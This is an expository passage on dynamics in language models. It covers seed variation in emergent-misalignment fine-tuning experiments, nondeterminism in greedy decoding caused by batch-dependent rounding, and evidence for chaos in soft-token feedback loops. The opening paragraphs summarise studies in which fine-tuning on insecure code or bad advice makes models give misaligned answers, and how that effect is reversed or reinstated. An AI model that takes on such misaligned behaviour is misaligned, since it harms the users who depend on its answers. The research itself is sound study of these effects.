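Drake and Eberstadt repeated one set-up with five seeds but compared only the final rates of misaligned answers, which were 4.75%, 5.12%, 5.50%, 2.88% and 0.12%. Each rate is based on 800 answers, so the last run produced a single misaligned one. That would have been practically impossible if its true rate were around 4.5%, like most of the others, so something about the run itself must have been different.

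The run with almost no misaligned answers seems to have been less unusual internally than in its answers. Drake and Eberstadt measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's hidden states in a direction associated with misaligned answers. The average over the five seeds was 7.9 units (standard deviation 1.2), and in this run the distance was still 6.6 units. For models trained on secure code, the average was only 0.4. The run may have stopped just short of a threshold, or this direction may not capture everything that determines the behaviour. Five runs are too few to tell whether the outcomes form two clusters.

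As with full training runs, differences between seeds are not evidence of sensitive dependence. If every run changed at nearly the same step, that would suggest that the transition is a reproducible part of the training path and that small differences have little effect on its timing. A twin experiment like that of Kwok and colleagues could test this directly by slightly changing one adapter weight and checking whether the transition happens at a different step.

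The data clearly have a large effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment was 52.5% lower on average in the code versions. Rao and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to reverse misalignment. About 40 safe examples seemed to be enough to reverse it and make the model resist further bad training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

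Li and colleagues could also predict, before any fine-tuning, which questions the fine-tuned model would answer harmfully. They measured how far the original model's hidden state for each question was from the average for the training examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and chose the layer that gave the best result, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. The method shows that much of the outcome depends on the original model and the data, but it does not forecast the step at which behaviour changes.

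## Tiny differences in ordinary text generation

A model's weights stay fixed after training, and at temperature 0 the software uses greedy decoding, so the same request should always produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't. Two answers to the same question can begin identically and then diverge, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that language models are chaotic.

### Why the same request gives different text

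Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect either. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 102 different totals from repeatedly shuffling and adding the same eight numbers.

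Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that the order of addition varies because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, add partial results in whatever order their parallel cores finish. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit, and an ordinary pass through a language model is just as repeatable.

The order of addition changes because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds up the pieces at the end. The server is deterministic if everybody's requests count as its input, but a single user sees unpredictable changes. Researchers testing for chaos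 have to hold the batch fixed because it is an outside influence.

Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Since only eight outputs differed from the rest at this point, most of the variety came from later tokens.

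The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of each sum no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 42 seconds with the rewritten calculations and 26 seconds with the original ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the same method in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that results with these calculations still depend on the type of GPU.

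### How much the answers vary

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They also compared the number formats BF16, FP16 and FP32. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 keeps 7 bits after the leading digit, while FP16 keeps 10. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps 23.

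The following standard deviations are for a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and the second doesn't.

| Model | Format | Accuracy (percentage points) | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| | FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BF16 | 1.71 | 211 |
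| | FP16 | 0 | 48 |
| | FP32 | 0 | 0 |

With only 30 problems, 9 percentage points is about three correct answers, which is still enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

Changing the number format alone has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and FP16. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical results, but 49–100% of answers differed between formats, depending on the model and benchmark.

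Different text can still produce the same result. When a Qwen model with 3 billion weights wrote short programs in both formats, only 26% of the pairs were identical, but in 98% of them the two programs either both passed their tests or both failed. On school mathematics problems, however, 19% of the model's answers were correct in one format and wrong in the other.

### Waiting for a near-tie

Rounding errors occur at every token, but they rarely change the text. They matter when the logit margin between the top two tokens is so small that an error can reverse their order.

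In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, was about 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step would have been enough to remove the lead "know" had in the first run.

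Du and colleagues found the same pattern in 100 mathematics answers from a model with 1.1 billion weights. In the 59 cases where the formats disagreed, the median margin at the first different token was about 0.00001, and 30 of the margins were exactly zero. The median was about 5.9 in matched cases where the formats agreed. The error accumulated over the model's 22 layers didn't distinguish the two groups.

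A margin alone doesn't show how large a disturbance inside the network is needed to change the next token. *How Stable Is the Next Token?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this directly, as the largest change in the internal state that leaves the model's preferred token essentially secure.

*Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) shows how often near-ties occur in speculative decoding, where a fast method drafts several tokens and the model checks them in one pass. The text should match ordinary greedy decoding, but checking several tokens together changes the rounding slightly. Of 2,700 texts of 100 tokens each, 94% matched exactly. The others split from the ordinary version at 47 distinct places, in 45 of the 300 prompts. The margin at these places was at most 0.023. Across all positions, the median margin was 3.0, and only 1.1% had a margin of 0.023 or less.

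These numbers help explain why long answers diverge so often. If 15% of prompts lead to a split within 100 tokens, and the risk stays the same throughout the text, about 80% will lead to a split within 1,000 tokens and over 99% within 3,000. A longer text contains more near-ties, so a split becomes more likely even if the rounding errors don't grow.

In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Georgii, Nakajima and colleagues argue instead that the chaotic dynamics of deep networks amplify the rounding noise. The two accounts predict different effects from shrinking the errors. In a chaotic system, making an error a thousand times smaller delays the separation by a fixed number of steps. If near-ties are responsible, smaller errors can flip fewer of them, so the typical wait before separation becomes roughly a thousand times longer.

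Yuan and colleagues' comparison of formats is good evidence against steady exponential growth from token to token, although a direct test would measure how the time of the first split depends on the size of the error. FP32 has 16 more binary digits than BF16, so its rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. If gaps doubled at every token, as they do at every step of the chaotic logistic map, FP32 would delay the split by only 16 tokens. Even if gaps grew by 1% per token, the delay would be about 1,100 tokens, and the model could write more than 32,000. Yet on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the share of answers that diverged fell from over 90% in BF16 to 2.2% in FP32.

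### Slopes in the millions

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, report far more dramatic figures. They shifted a prompt's embeddings by a tiny distance ε and measured how far the final hidden state moved:

sensitivity = distance moved by the final hidden state / ε

They found three regimes in both models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B:

- In the stable regime, the shift is so small that rounding removes it and the output doesn't change at all.
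- In the chaotic regime, the shift survives, but rounding errors have more influence on the output than the shift itself.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the shift is large enough for its real effect to outweigh the rounding errors.

They then moved prompts along a line in tiny steps, using 32-bit arithmetic, and calculated the sensitivity for each step. The median was zero, but the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

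Islam and colleagues explain how both can be true. Most steps change nothing, but occasionally a number rounds the other way and the hidden state jumps. Suppose one step in a hundred causes a jump of 0.0001 and each step is 10⁻¹² long. The sensitivity at the jump is 100 million, so the mean is a million and the median is zero. A step ten times shorter across the same jump would have ten times the sensitivity, even though the hidden state would move no further. In the actual measurements, the hidden state never moved more than about 0.015 from its starting point, despite the enormous mean.

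These slopes describe a single pass through the model, in which nothing repeats, and they come from dividing a small jump by a much smaller step. They therefore don't show exponential growth over time. The same kind of division can produce a false Lyapunov exponent when the offset between two copies is smaller than the rounding errors.

Other results in the paper suggest that rounding is responsible. The largest shift that left the output unchanged was around 10⁻¹⁰ in almost all of the 4,096 directions tested, although the model's real sensitivity in those directions ranged from 615 to nearly zero. The boundaries between the regimes also moved to larger shifts when the researchers used the BF16 number format and to smaller ones when they used 64-bit arithmetic.

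Averaging removes most of the rounding noise. In the most sensitive direction for one prompt, a single measurement gave a sensitivity of over 900. When Islam and colleagues added small random shifts and averaged 100 runs, the estimate was near 600, close to the 615 calculated from the model's derivatives. That sensitivity is large, but it corresponds to an average growth of only about 22% per layer over Llama's 32 layers, and the growth stops at the last layer.

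The researchers also tested a near-tie. They adjusted the embeddings of "The capital of France is" until two tokens had almost equal logits, then made a grid of even smaller shifts, about 200 cells wide and 200 high. Between 15% and 16% of pairs of neighbouring cells had different winning tokens, compared with less than 1% if a single straight boundary crossed the grid and half if a coin toss decided each cell. The winner at a near-tie is very sensitive to rounding. But the researchers had to create this tie, since the prompt normally has a clear winner, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary text is this fragile.

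### Two copies of a long answer

Chaos in generated text would require disturbances to grow over many tokens. Jaca and colleagues looked for this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They shifted the prompt's embeddings slightly and compared the answers the original and shifted prompts produced under greedy decoding.

In about 90% of pairs, the gap between the hidden states stayed small until one token differed and then jumped, as described earlier. Before the jump the gap sometimes shrank, which gave a negative exponent for this part of the text. The remaining pairs, roughly 10%, were less regular. Exponential curves generally fitted poorly, so the researchers also recorded how many tokens the model wrote before the first difference.

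Jaca and colleagues attribute the delay to a hidden disturbance that the model's attention amplifies until it can change a token. The measurements fit a simpler explanation at least as well, in which the disturbance stays about the same size until the text reaches a near-tie between candidate tokens. Recording the logit margin at each split would help decide between the two explanations. If the disturbance grows, later splits should occur at larger margins.

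Unlike in the usual twin test, the altered prompt also stays in the model's context, so it disturbs every new token directly.

To see how much this matters, the researchers limited attention to the most recent w tokens:

- When w was 1, a token could attend only to itself, and the copies never diverged.
- With very small windows, they diverged almost at once.
- With medium windows, they never diverged, because the altered prompt dropped out of view while both copies were still writing the same words.
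- With large windows, the prompt stayed in view and the copies diverged after a delay.

Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the disturbance, which must be true because only attention passes information between tokens. The results for medium windows are more informative. The gap died out once the prompt was no longer visible, whereas in a chaotic system a small gap keeps growing after its cause is gone. This suggests that the text itself doesn't sustain the disturbance before a token changes.

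The disturbances were also too small by the paper's own standard. Jaca and colleagues say that a disturbance must exceed the rounding floor of their 16-bit calculations, which they put at about 0.0005. But the disturbances in their main experiments measured 0.00035 or 0.0004, and those in the attention-window experiment only 0.0001.

The comparison isn't exact, because 0.0005 is the spacing between neighbouring FP16 numbers from 0.5 to 1, and smaller numbers are closer together. The disturbance also grows in the first few layers. Except for the smallest shifts, its size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the original shift, which suggests that much of it came from the shift rather than from rounding. However, the reported sizes are for the whole shift. A shift of 0.0004 spread evenly over the 1,536 numbers in a single token's embedding would change each by only about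 0.00001, and rounding could remove part of such a change or alter its direction. Repeating the experiment in 32-bit arithmetic, with shifts spanning several powers of ten, would show whether rounding affected the results.

### Patterns in the hidden states

Jaca and colleagues also made recurrence plots and estimated the correlation dimension of the hidden states. After the first layer, the plots consisted mostly of scattered points. After the last layer, they contained many short diagonal lines, which the researchers compare to those of the chaotic Lorenz system.

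Ordinary features of text could produce much of this structure. Hidden states in the last layer reflect meaning, so they resemble each other while the text stays on one subject. The researchers matched blocks in the plots to changes of subject, and stripes to numbered lists and other repeated formats. Slowly varying noise could also produce the structure, and the paper describes no comparison with surrogate data.

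The correlation dimension has similar limits. Jaca and colleagues found a scaling pattern in the last layer that they consider consistent with low-dimensional chaos. But by a rule that Bradley and Kantz cite, estimating a dimension D requires 42^D points, so the context's maximum of 3,096 tokens is enough only for dimensions up to about 2.1. Jaca and colleagues treat the dimension as a rough sign of structure and don't rely on its exact value.

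The pattern in the last layer broke down when the researchers sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6. They take this as further evidence that deterministic chaos produces the pattern. The pattern could also arise because greedy decoding tends to repeat phrases, which puts many hidden states close together. Comparing greedy and sampled texts with the same amount of repetition would separate these explanations.

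### The claim that reasoning comes from chaos

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that a model's ability to reason arises from a chaotic process. They measure it with what they call a quasi-Lyapunov exponent. If a disturbance has size δₘ at layer m and δₙ at a later layer n, the exponent is

λ = ln(δₙ/δₘ) / (n − m)

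Li and colleagues use the word "quasi" because each layer applies a different rule and the number of layers is finite. They also define a version for generated text that counts generation steps instead of layers, but their experiments concern the layers.

Their main test used a Qwen model with 40 layers and the input "Cats are animals". They changed one number in a hidden state and measured how much each number in the next layer changed in response. In the early layers, most responses were smaller than the original change, while in the deep layers most were larger. They say the deep layers contain chaotic regions.

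A response across one layer shows only that this layer can magnify a change. The next layer might shrink it again, just as the gap in the stable two-number rule grew tenfold before dying away. Jaca and colleagues followed a disturbance through a whole model and found nearly the opposite of the one-layer measurements: it grew in the first layers and shrank in the last. The models and methods differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that growth measured one layer at a time doesn't reliably predict what happens over the full depth.

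Li and colleagues also found that the hidden states themselves get longer, by about 32% per layer up to layer 9 and 8% per layer after that. This growth is exponential, but it doesn't show that the hidden states are pointing in increasingly different directions. If two hidden states both double in length, the distance between them doubles even if the angle between them stays the same.

The evidence about reasoning comes from 11,528 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. When the researchers set the smallest 5% of the values in every layer's output to zero, accuracy fell by more than 20%. In a finer series of tests that zeroed smaller percentages, it fell by nearly 14%. They regard this as sensitivity to initial conditions. But a test of that sensitivity changes the starting state once and then leaves the system alone, whereas these tests damaged the calculation at every layer. Many non-chaotic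 machines would also work badly if every component lost some of its parts.

The exponent would support the claim about reasoning only if it predicted something about reasoning. For example, models with higher exponents might solve more multi-step problems, but no more problems that need only a memorised fact. Li and colleagues didn't test this or their suggestion that chaos causes models to make up facts.

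### The finite number of possible texts

There is also a mathematical objection to calling greedy text generation chaotic. A model that sees only a fixed number of recent tokens has finitely many possible contexts, and Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, proves that greedy decoding must then end in a repeating cycle:

1. Let M be the number of possible contexts.
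2. After M steps, the model has passed through M + 1 contexts, counting the first, so at least one has occurred twice.
3. The next token depends only on the context, so everything that followed the first occurrence also follows the second.

The proof assumes that the software always breaks exact ties the same way and that the arithmetic never varies, so it doesn't hold if batch sizes change. When both assumptions hold, the motion eventually repeats, so it isn't chaotic under the strict definition.

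The Lyapunov exponent is also a problem, because the gap between two different contexts has both a smallest possible size (one different token) and a largest. If the largest is a million times the smallest, the average growth rate over n tokens is at most ln(1,000,000)/n, or about 13.8/n. This limit is 0.014 after 1,000 tokens and 0.000014 after a million, so the average growth rate can only tend to zero.

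The cycle may be far too long to matter, however. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and processes up to 1,024 at a time, which gives about 10^4,814 possible contexts. No real text is nearly that long, and over a few thousand tokens the output can be varied and highly sensitive to small changes. The loops that people actually see, in which a model repeats the same phrase after a page or less, must have a cause other than the finite number of states, perhaps the model's tendency to copy earlier text. Pakniyat nevertheless calls looping a direct consequence of that finite number.

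The reply is right about sensitivity, but it doesn't show that text generation is chaotic over realistic lengths. A computer running the logistic map also has finitely many states, but in standard double precision a gap can double about fifty times before it fills the interval, which is plenty to observe exponential growth. In generated text, by contrast, the smallest visible difference is a whole token, and one different token is often enough to change the rest of the answer.

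With soft tokens, differences can again be arbitrarily small because the model can feed back any mixture of embeddings. As the temperature approaches zero, Jones's loop becomes greedy decoding with a fixed prompt and a single fed-back token, so it has only 151,936 possible states. At higher temperatures, researchers can follow a tiny difference for as long as they like.

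## Models that feed on their own continuous output

Some developers already feed soft tokens back into models. In a method called Soft Thinking, a model reasons by reading these weighted averages instead of a single token at each step. Jones's study of this kind of loop provides the most detailed evidence of chaos in a released language model.

### A loop with only two tokens

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, analyses a version simple enough to work out by hand. Only two tokens, A and B, compete, and the model reads a mixture of the two. Let u be A's share minus B's share, so that u is 1 for pure A, 0 for an equal mixture and −1 for pure B. If the logits change in proportion to the mixture, and neither token has an overall advantage, the next mixture is

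u′ = tanh(L × u / 2T)

where T is the temperature and L, the coupling, measures how strongly each token favours itself as the next one. With L = 4 and T = 1, a mixture that starts with 60% A goes to 69%, 82% and 93%, and settles near 98%. At a temperature of 4, it goes to 55% and 52.5% and approaches an equal mixture. Each step multiplies a small u by L/2T, so the behaviour switches where L/T is 2.

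That switch is a bifurcation, but the loop is not chaotic on either side of it. With a positive coupling, a larger u always gives a larger u′, so every run moves in one direction toward a fixed point. For chaos, the rule would have to make u′ rise with u over part of the range and fall over another part, as the logistic map does.

In pretrained models, Backour found the coupling was mostly above 2, so small imbalances grow. The network also distorts mixtures within a single pass. When Backour blended the embeddings of three words, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked for the colour, the model predicted red with 99.5% probability on average.

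### The full loop

Jones's loop uses the whole network and all the tokens in its vocabulary. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most closely studied model, it starts with a fixed prompt of 37 tokens, in which the user just says "Hello!" to a model that has been told it is talking with another AI. After the prompt comes a single embedding x, a list of 896 numbers. The model computes the probability p of every token at temperature T, and the next state is

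F(x) = the sum of p × e over all tokens

where e is the token's embedding. This new soft token replaces x in the same position, so the text never gets longer. The published version of Soft Thinking keeps only the most probable tokens, but Jones keeps all of them so that the map is smooth. Since F(x) is always an average of embeddings, the state can't leave the region that the embeddings enclose, and the motion is bounded.

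Jones varies the temperature and the strength of steering. Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden states at a middle layer. The main vector is the average hidden state for eight philosophical sentences minus the average for eight neutral ones. At a strength of 0.07, the added vector is 7% as long as a typical hidden state. The steering strength is a control setting, like r in the logistic map, and the model's weights don't change.

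### How one step stretches a difference

Suppose that x changes by a very small amount δx. The effect on the next soft token follows in four steps:

1. The network's last hidden state h changes by δh = J × δx, where J is the network's Jacobian.
2. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses the same embeddings for input and output, so a token's logit is the product e · h, and it changes by e · δh.
3. The token's probability changes by (p/T) × (e · δh − the average of e · δh over all tokens). Tokens whose logits rise more than average gain probability.
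4. Multiplying each change in probability by the token's embedding and adding up gives (1/T) × C × δh, where C is the covariance of the embeddings, a table of how widely they spread around their average when each token counts in proportion to its probability.

The derivative of the loop is therefore

DF = (1/T) × C × J

In models with separate output embeddings, C is the covariance between the input and output embeddings. Jones checked the formula against derivatives calculated through the full network, and the two agreed to about one part in ten trillion.

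The covariance is large when tokens with very different embeddings compete. If just two tokens share the probability and their embeddings are one unit apart, C is p × (1 − p) along the line between them. Dividing by T gives the amount by which this part of the loop stretches a difference:

| Temperature | Exact tie | Logit margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.00045 |
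| 0.01 | 25 | 4 × 10⁻⁴² |

At high temperatures the stretching is weak, regardless of the margin. The variance of any set of values is at most a quarter of their squared range, so C is at most d²/4, where d is the largest distance between two embeddings. If the network never stretches a difference by more than a factor of M, one step of the loop stretches it by a factor of at most d²M/(4T). When T is above d²M/4, every step brings all pairs of states closer together, so every run converges to the same fixed point.

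This proof gives a very cautious temperature threshold because it assumes the worst possible stretching at every step, which never happens in practice. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold is at least 2,700 at every steering strength that Jones sampled, while the highest temperature at which long runs without steering showed chaos was about 1.9.

If the margin between the top two tokens always stays above some fixed amount, a low enough temperature makes the stretching negligible and chaos impossible. Near a tie, however, the stretching grows as 1/T, so a trajectory that keeps returning to near-ties could be chaotic even at a low temperature. In Jones's long runs without steering, chaos occurred between temperatures of about 0.63 and 1.9, interrupted by ranges with repeating cycles.

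The covariance alone cannot produce chaos. If the network passed its input straight to its output and used the same embeddings for both, a quantity that Jones calls the energy would fall at every step until the state stopped moving. Cycles and chaos therefore depend on what the network's layers do. But the growth that steering adds seems to come mainly from competition between tokens. The step from hidden state to soft token stretched relative differences about 13 times as much in chaotic loops as in nearly unsteered loops at the same temperature, while the stretching inside the network was almost the same.

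### Where the loop is chaotic

Jones's main map covers 262,144 combinations of temperature and steering strength in Qwen2.5-0.5B. About 30% of them counted as chaotic by the test described earlier (a positive exponent and no cycle of up to 32 steps). Of 192 chaotic combinations chosen at random, 143 (74%) still hadn't settled into a cycle after 100,000 steps.

Jones chose this region after looking at exploratory scans, so the 30% is not typical of the model as a whole. Over a much wider range of settings with the same prompt, 7% of the combinations were chaotic. More importantly, the chaos fills whole areas of the map and held up under several checks. In one, a separately written program for the same network gave exponents of 0.098 and 0.354 at two settings where the original gave 0.113 and 0.359.

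At one strongly chaotic setting, Jones measured the four largest exponents as 0.274, −1.052, −1.486 and −1.856 per step. Differences grow in one direction and shrink quickly in the others, as expected from the stretching and folding of a chaotic attractor. A standard formula uses these exponents to estimate the attractor's dimension as 1 + 0.274/1.052, or about 1.26, even though the state has 896 numbers. The correlation-dimension method yielded no usable power law for the same attractor, so it could not provide an estimate of the dimension.

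The chaos does not depend on the philosophical content of the steering vector. In one scan, the philosophy vector made 6.8% of settings chaotic, and three random vectors of the same length made 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5% chaotic. Every prompt Jones tried also produced some chaos, including prompts consisting of a single random vector, but the settings that were chaotic varied from prompt to prompt. Only 3% were chaotic for at least half of the 19 prompts compared.

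Chaos also appeared in larger models from three families. Eleven of fourteen ordinary models became chaotic at some temperatures without any steering. With steering, 20.8% of the settings in a scan of Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, had only a narrow band of chaos, with six of 1,024 settings confirmed chaotic. There was no simple trend with size, since Qwen2.5-14B was chaotic at more temperatures than the 7-billion-weight version on all eight prompts in a planned comparison.

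### Repeating texts and sudden switches

Periodic windows, ranges of settings where the loop settles into a cycle, lie between the chaotic areas. Writing down the most likely token at each step turns a cycle into text. One three-step cycle repeats a blank line, "The" and "existence". A two-step cycle produces "is it is it". At some settings both cycles are stable, and the starting embedding determines which one the loop reaches.

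A small change in steering strength can switch the loop from one kind of behaviour to another. At a strength of 0.0642, with the usual starting embedding, the loop repeats "The existence". At 0.0652 it is chaotic, and its text alternates irregularly between "The question" and "The existence". The model, prompt and temperature are the same in both cases. Bifurcations between the two strengths cause the switch, and chaos is the behaviour on one side of it.

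Some of these switches are predictable in detail. The "is it" cycle disappears at a fold, where a stable cycle meets an unstable one and both vanish. Just past the fold, the loop still moves very slowly through the place where the cycle used to be, as if squeezing through a bottleneck. Along the critical direction, each repetition of the two-step cycle changes the state's position u according to

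u′ = u + aε + bu²

where ε is the distance past the fold and a and b come from the network's derivatives. The number of repetitions needed to cross a bottleneck of the width Jones used is approximately

n = (2/κ) × arctan(0.1/κ), with κ = √(abε)

At this fold, ab is about 123. For ε = 0.00001, κ is 0.035 and the formula gives about 70 repetitions, close to the 71 the network took.

To test the method properly, Jones located four other folds and forecast 48 passage times before running the trajectories. Forecasts from this type of formula came within one repetition of the measured time in 42 cases. The other six were all at the same fold and were 3–5% too long. After the first half of the test, Jones changed which of two forecasting formulas counted as the main one. This slightly weakens the result, but nobody fitted any numbers to the trajectories.

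The forecasts work because the motion through the bottleneck is not chaotic. The timing depends on one slowly changing number, and differences in the other directions shrink away. After leaving the bottleneck, the same loop moves irregularly before returning to it.

The three-step cycle leads to chaos by another route, period doubling. As steering increases, it becomes a cycle of 6, 12, 24 and more steps, and the doublings come closer and closer together. For the logistic map, the first three doublings come at r = 3, about 3.449 and about 3.544, so the first gap is about 4.75 times the second. In many systems, the ratio of successive gaps approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692. Jones followed the language model's loop through nine doublings and found ratios of 14.93, 3.12, 4.50, 4.62, 4.662, 4.667 and 4.6688.

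This agreement is strong evidence that the loop follows a simple folding rule near these settings, because rounding noise would be very unlikely to reproduce the constant so closely. A smaller series of doublings in Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with a ratio of 4.665.

### Chaos that the text doesn't show

The text can be periodic while the state is chaotic. In one loop steered with a hostility vector, the most likely tokens repeated the same seven-token sequence for 2,000 steps, although the largest Lyapunov exponent was positive (0.091). At one position, the most likely token was always a double line break, but its probability varied irregularly between 0.235 and 0.254.

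Of 182 chaotic loops on the line of settings that Jones examined, 65 produced text that repeated exactly. Someone who saw only the text would classify all 65 as periodic. A researcher needs the probabilities or the hidden states to detect the chaos.

### Proved cycles and measured chaos

The Lyapunov exponents and the Feigenbaum ratios are measurements made with finite precision over finite runs, but Jones has proofs for three of the cycles. The proofs use interval arithmetic, in which a computer replaces every number with a range that is certain to contain the true value.

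Repeatedly taking the cosine of a number is a small example. The cosine of any number between 0.6 and 0.9 lies between 0.62 and 0.83, which is inside the original range, so the range must contain a fixed point, a number that equals its own cosine. The slope of the cosine never exceeds 0.79 in size in this range, so nearby values converge to that point.

The proofs for the language model apply a more elaborate version of this method to all 24 layers and the full vocabulary. They show that the loop has an eight-step cycle at one setting, and both a two-step and a three-step cycle at another. Each cycle is stable, so all states close enough to it converge to it. The same model can therefore have two different stable behaviours at the same setting, though the proofs don't establish which of the two the usual starting embedding reaches.

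The loop is therefore not chaotic in any of the three proved cycles. Nobody has proved that any of the chaotic loops stays chaotic forever. Jones cites computer-assisted proofs of chaos in systems with only a few variables, but none in a transformer. The evidence for chaos in the language model is good by the usual experimental standards, because the exponents from two methods agree and most sampled loops last for 100,000 steps.

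### Changing only the batch

Jones also tested how the loops respond to rounding. As in ordinary generation, batching requests differently changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change how the sums are rounded. Jones ran each loop twice from the same start in float64, which keeps about 16 decimal digits, and changed only the batch.

| | Chaotic loops | Periodic loops |
|---|---|---|
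| Tested | 192 | 192 |
| States moved more than 1% apart within 1,500 steps | 190 | 10 |
| Most likely tokens differed in the last 500 steps | 173 | 7 |

The two runs were identical to the last bit when the batch layout was the same, so rounding was the only source of the difference. The same pattern appeared in three larger models, where all 68 chaotic loops separated, compared with one of 68 periodic loops.

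The timing also matched what chaos predicts. If the first rounding difference has relative size d and the exponent is λ, the states should be 1% apart after about

ln(0.01/d)/λ steps

The median loop separated within about 10% of the predicted time. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, a difference of 10⁻¹⁵ should take about 100 steps to grow to 1%, and a difference of 10⁻⁷ should take about 38.

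The formula also shows why this test needs high precision. In BF16, rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. At an exponent of 0.3, a difference of that size reaches 1% in about three steps, which leaves few steps in which to observe growth. In Jones's BF16 runs, nearly all the loops separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones, so separation in BF16 is not evidence of chaos.

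In float64, rounding errors arise at every step of the periodic loops too, but these loops aren't chaotic, so the errors shrink again. Some periodic loops did separate when Jones deliberately added larger differences, of about one part in a billion or more. More than 10% separated, which exceeded a limit Jones had set in advance, probably because the change pushed some runs into another basin. A few separations therefore don't show that a loop is chaotic, and their timing is better evidence.

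Higher precision only delays the separation of a chaotic soft-token loop, whereas it kept most ordinary greedy answers from diverging at all.

### From the loop to answers

Soft Thinking uses a growing context, so Jones tested separately whether batch size changes its answers. With its published settings, Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers to 21% of 256 school mathematics problems when the batch size changed from 16 to 8. When Jones forced both runs to read the same recorded soft tokens, only 6% of the answers changed, so most of the effect came from feeding the differences back into the model.

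However, continuous feedback may not be the cause. When the model read only the most probable token at each step of the same procedure, 17.6% of its answers changed, which is not clearly different from 21%. The procedure also worked badly in this model, which solved fewer than a third of the problems. In three stronger reasoning models, nearly all the changes were on problems where the model ran out of steps. When the model finished within the step limit in both batches, only 3 of 480 Soft Thinking answers changed.

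The study also tested whether chaos helps models reason. Jones gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 4,000 two-digit multiplication problems and checked whether the soft-token loop was chaotic for each prompt. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on the prompts with chaotic loops. After Jones adjusted for measures of difficulty chosen in advance, the difference was +0.15 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 1.7.

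The model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer explained nearly all of the original gap. A plausible reason is that hard problems make the model spread its probability over more tokens, which increases the covariance in the loop's derivative. Difficulty would then cause both the chaos and the mistakes.

Jones also compared results on the same problem under slightly different steering, which changed whether the loop was chaotic for 508 of 1,000 prompts. Accuracy was 0.36 points higher in chaotic settings, but the interval, from −0.36 to 1.08, includes zero. These tests covered only ordinary sampled answers to one kind of problem, and they give no sign that chaos helps or harms the model.

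These results don't show that ordinary generation, which uses whole tokens and a growing context, is chaotic. A longer window made chaos more common. Qwen2.5-7B was chaotic at a third of the tested temperatures when it read one soft token, and at more than four fifths when it read the last 8 or 16. But those windows also had a fixed length, so the result may not apply to text that keeps growing.

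### Transformers that repeat their layers

Looped transformers also feed back a continuous state, but inside the network, before choosing a token. This loop does not use temperature or average embeddings, so its derivative has a different form.

*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured the Lyapunov spectrum (the full set of exponents) of two such models. Ouro-1.4B was mildly chaotic over the measured steps, while Huginn-0125 converged in every direction. Judging by the largest exponent at eight checkpoints from its training, Huginn became convergent early and stayed that way.

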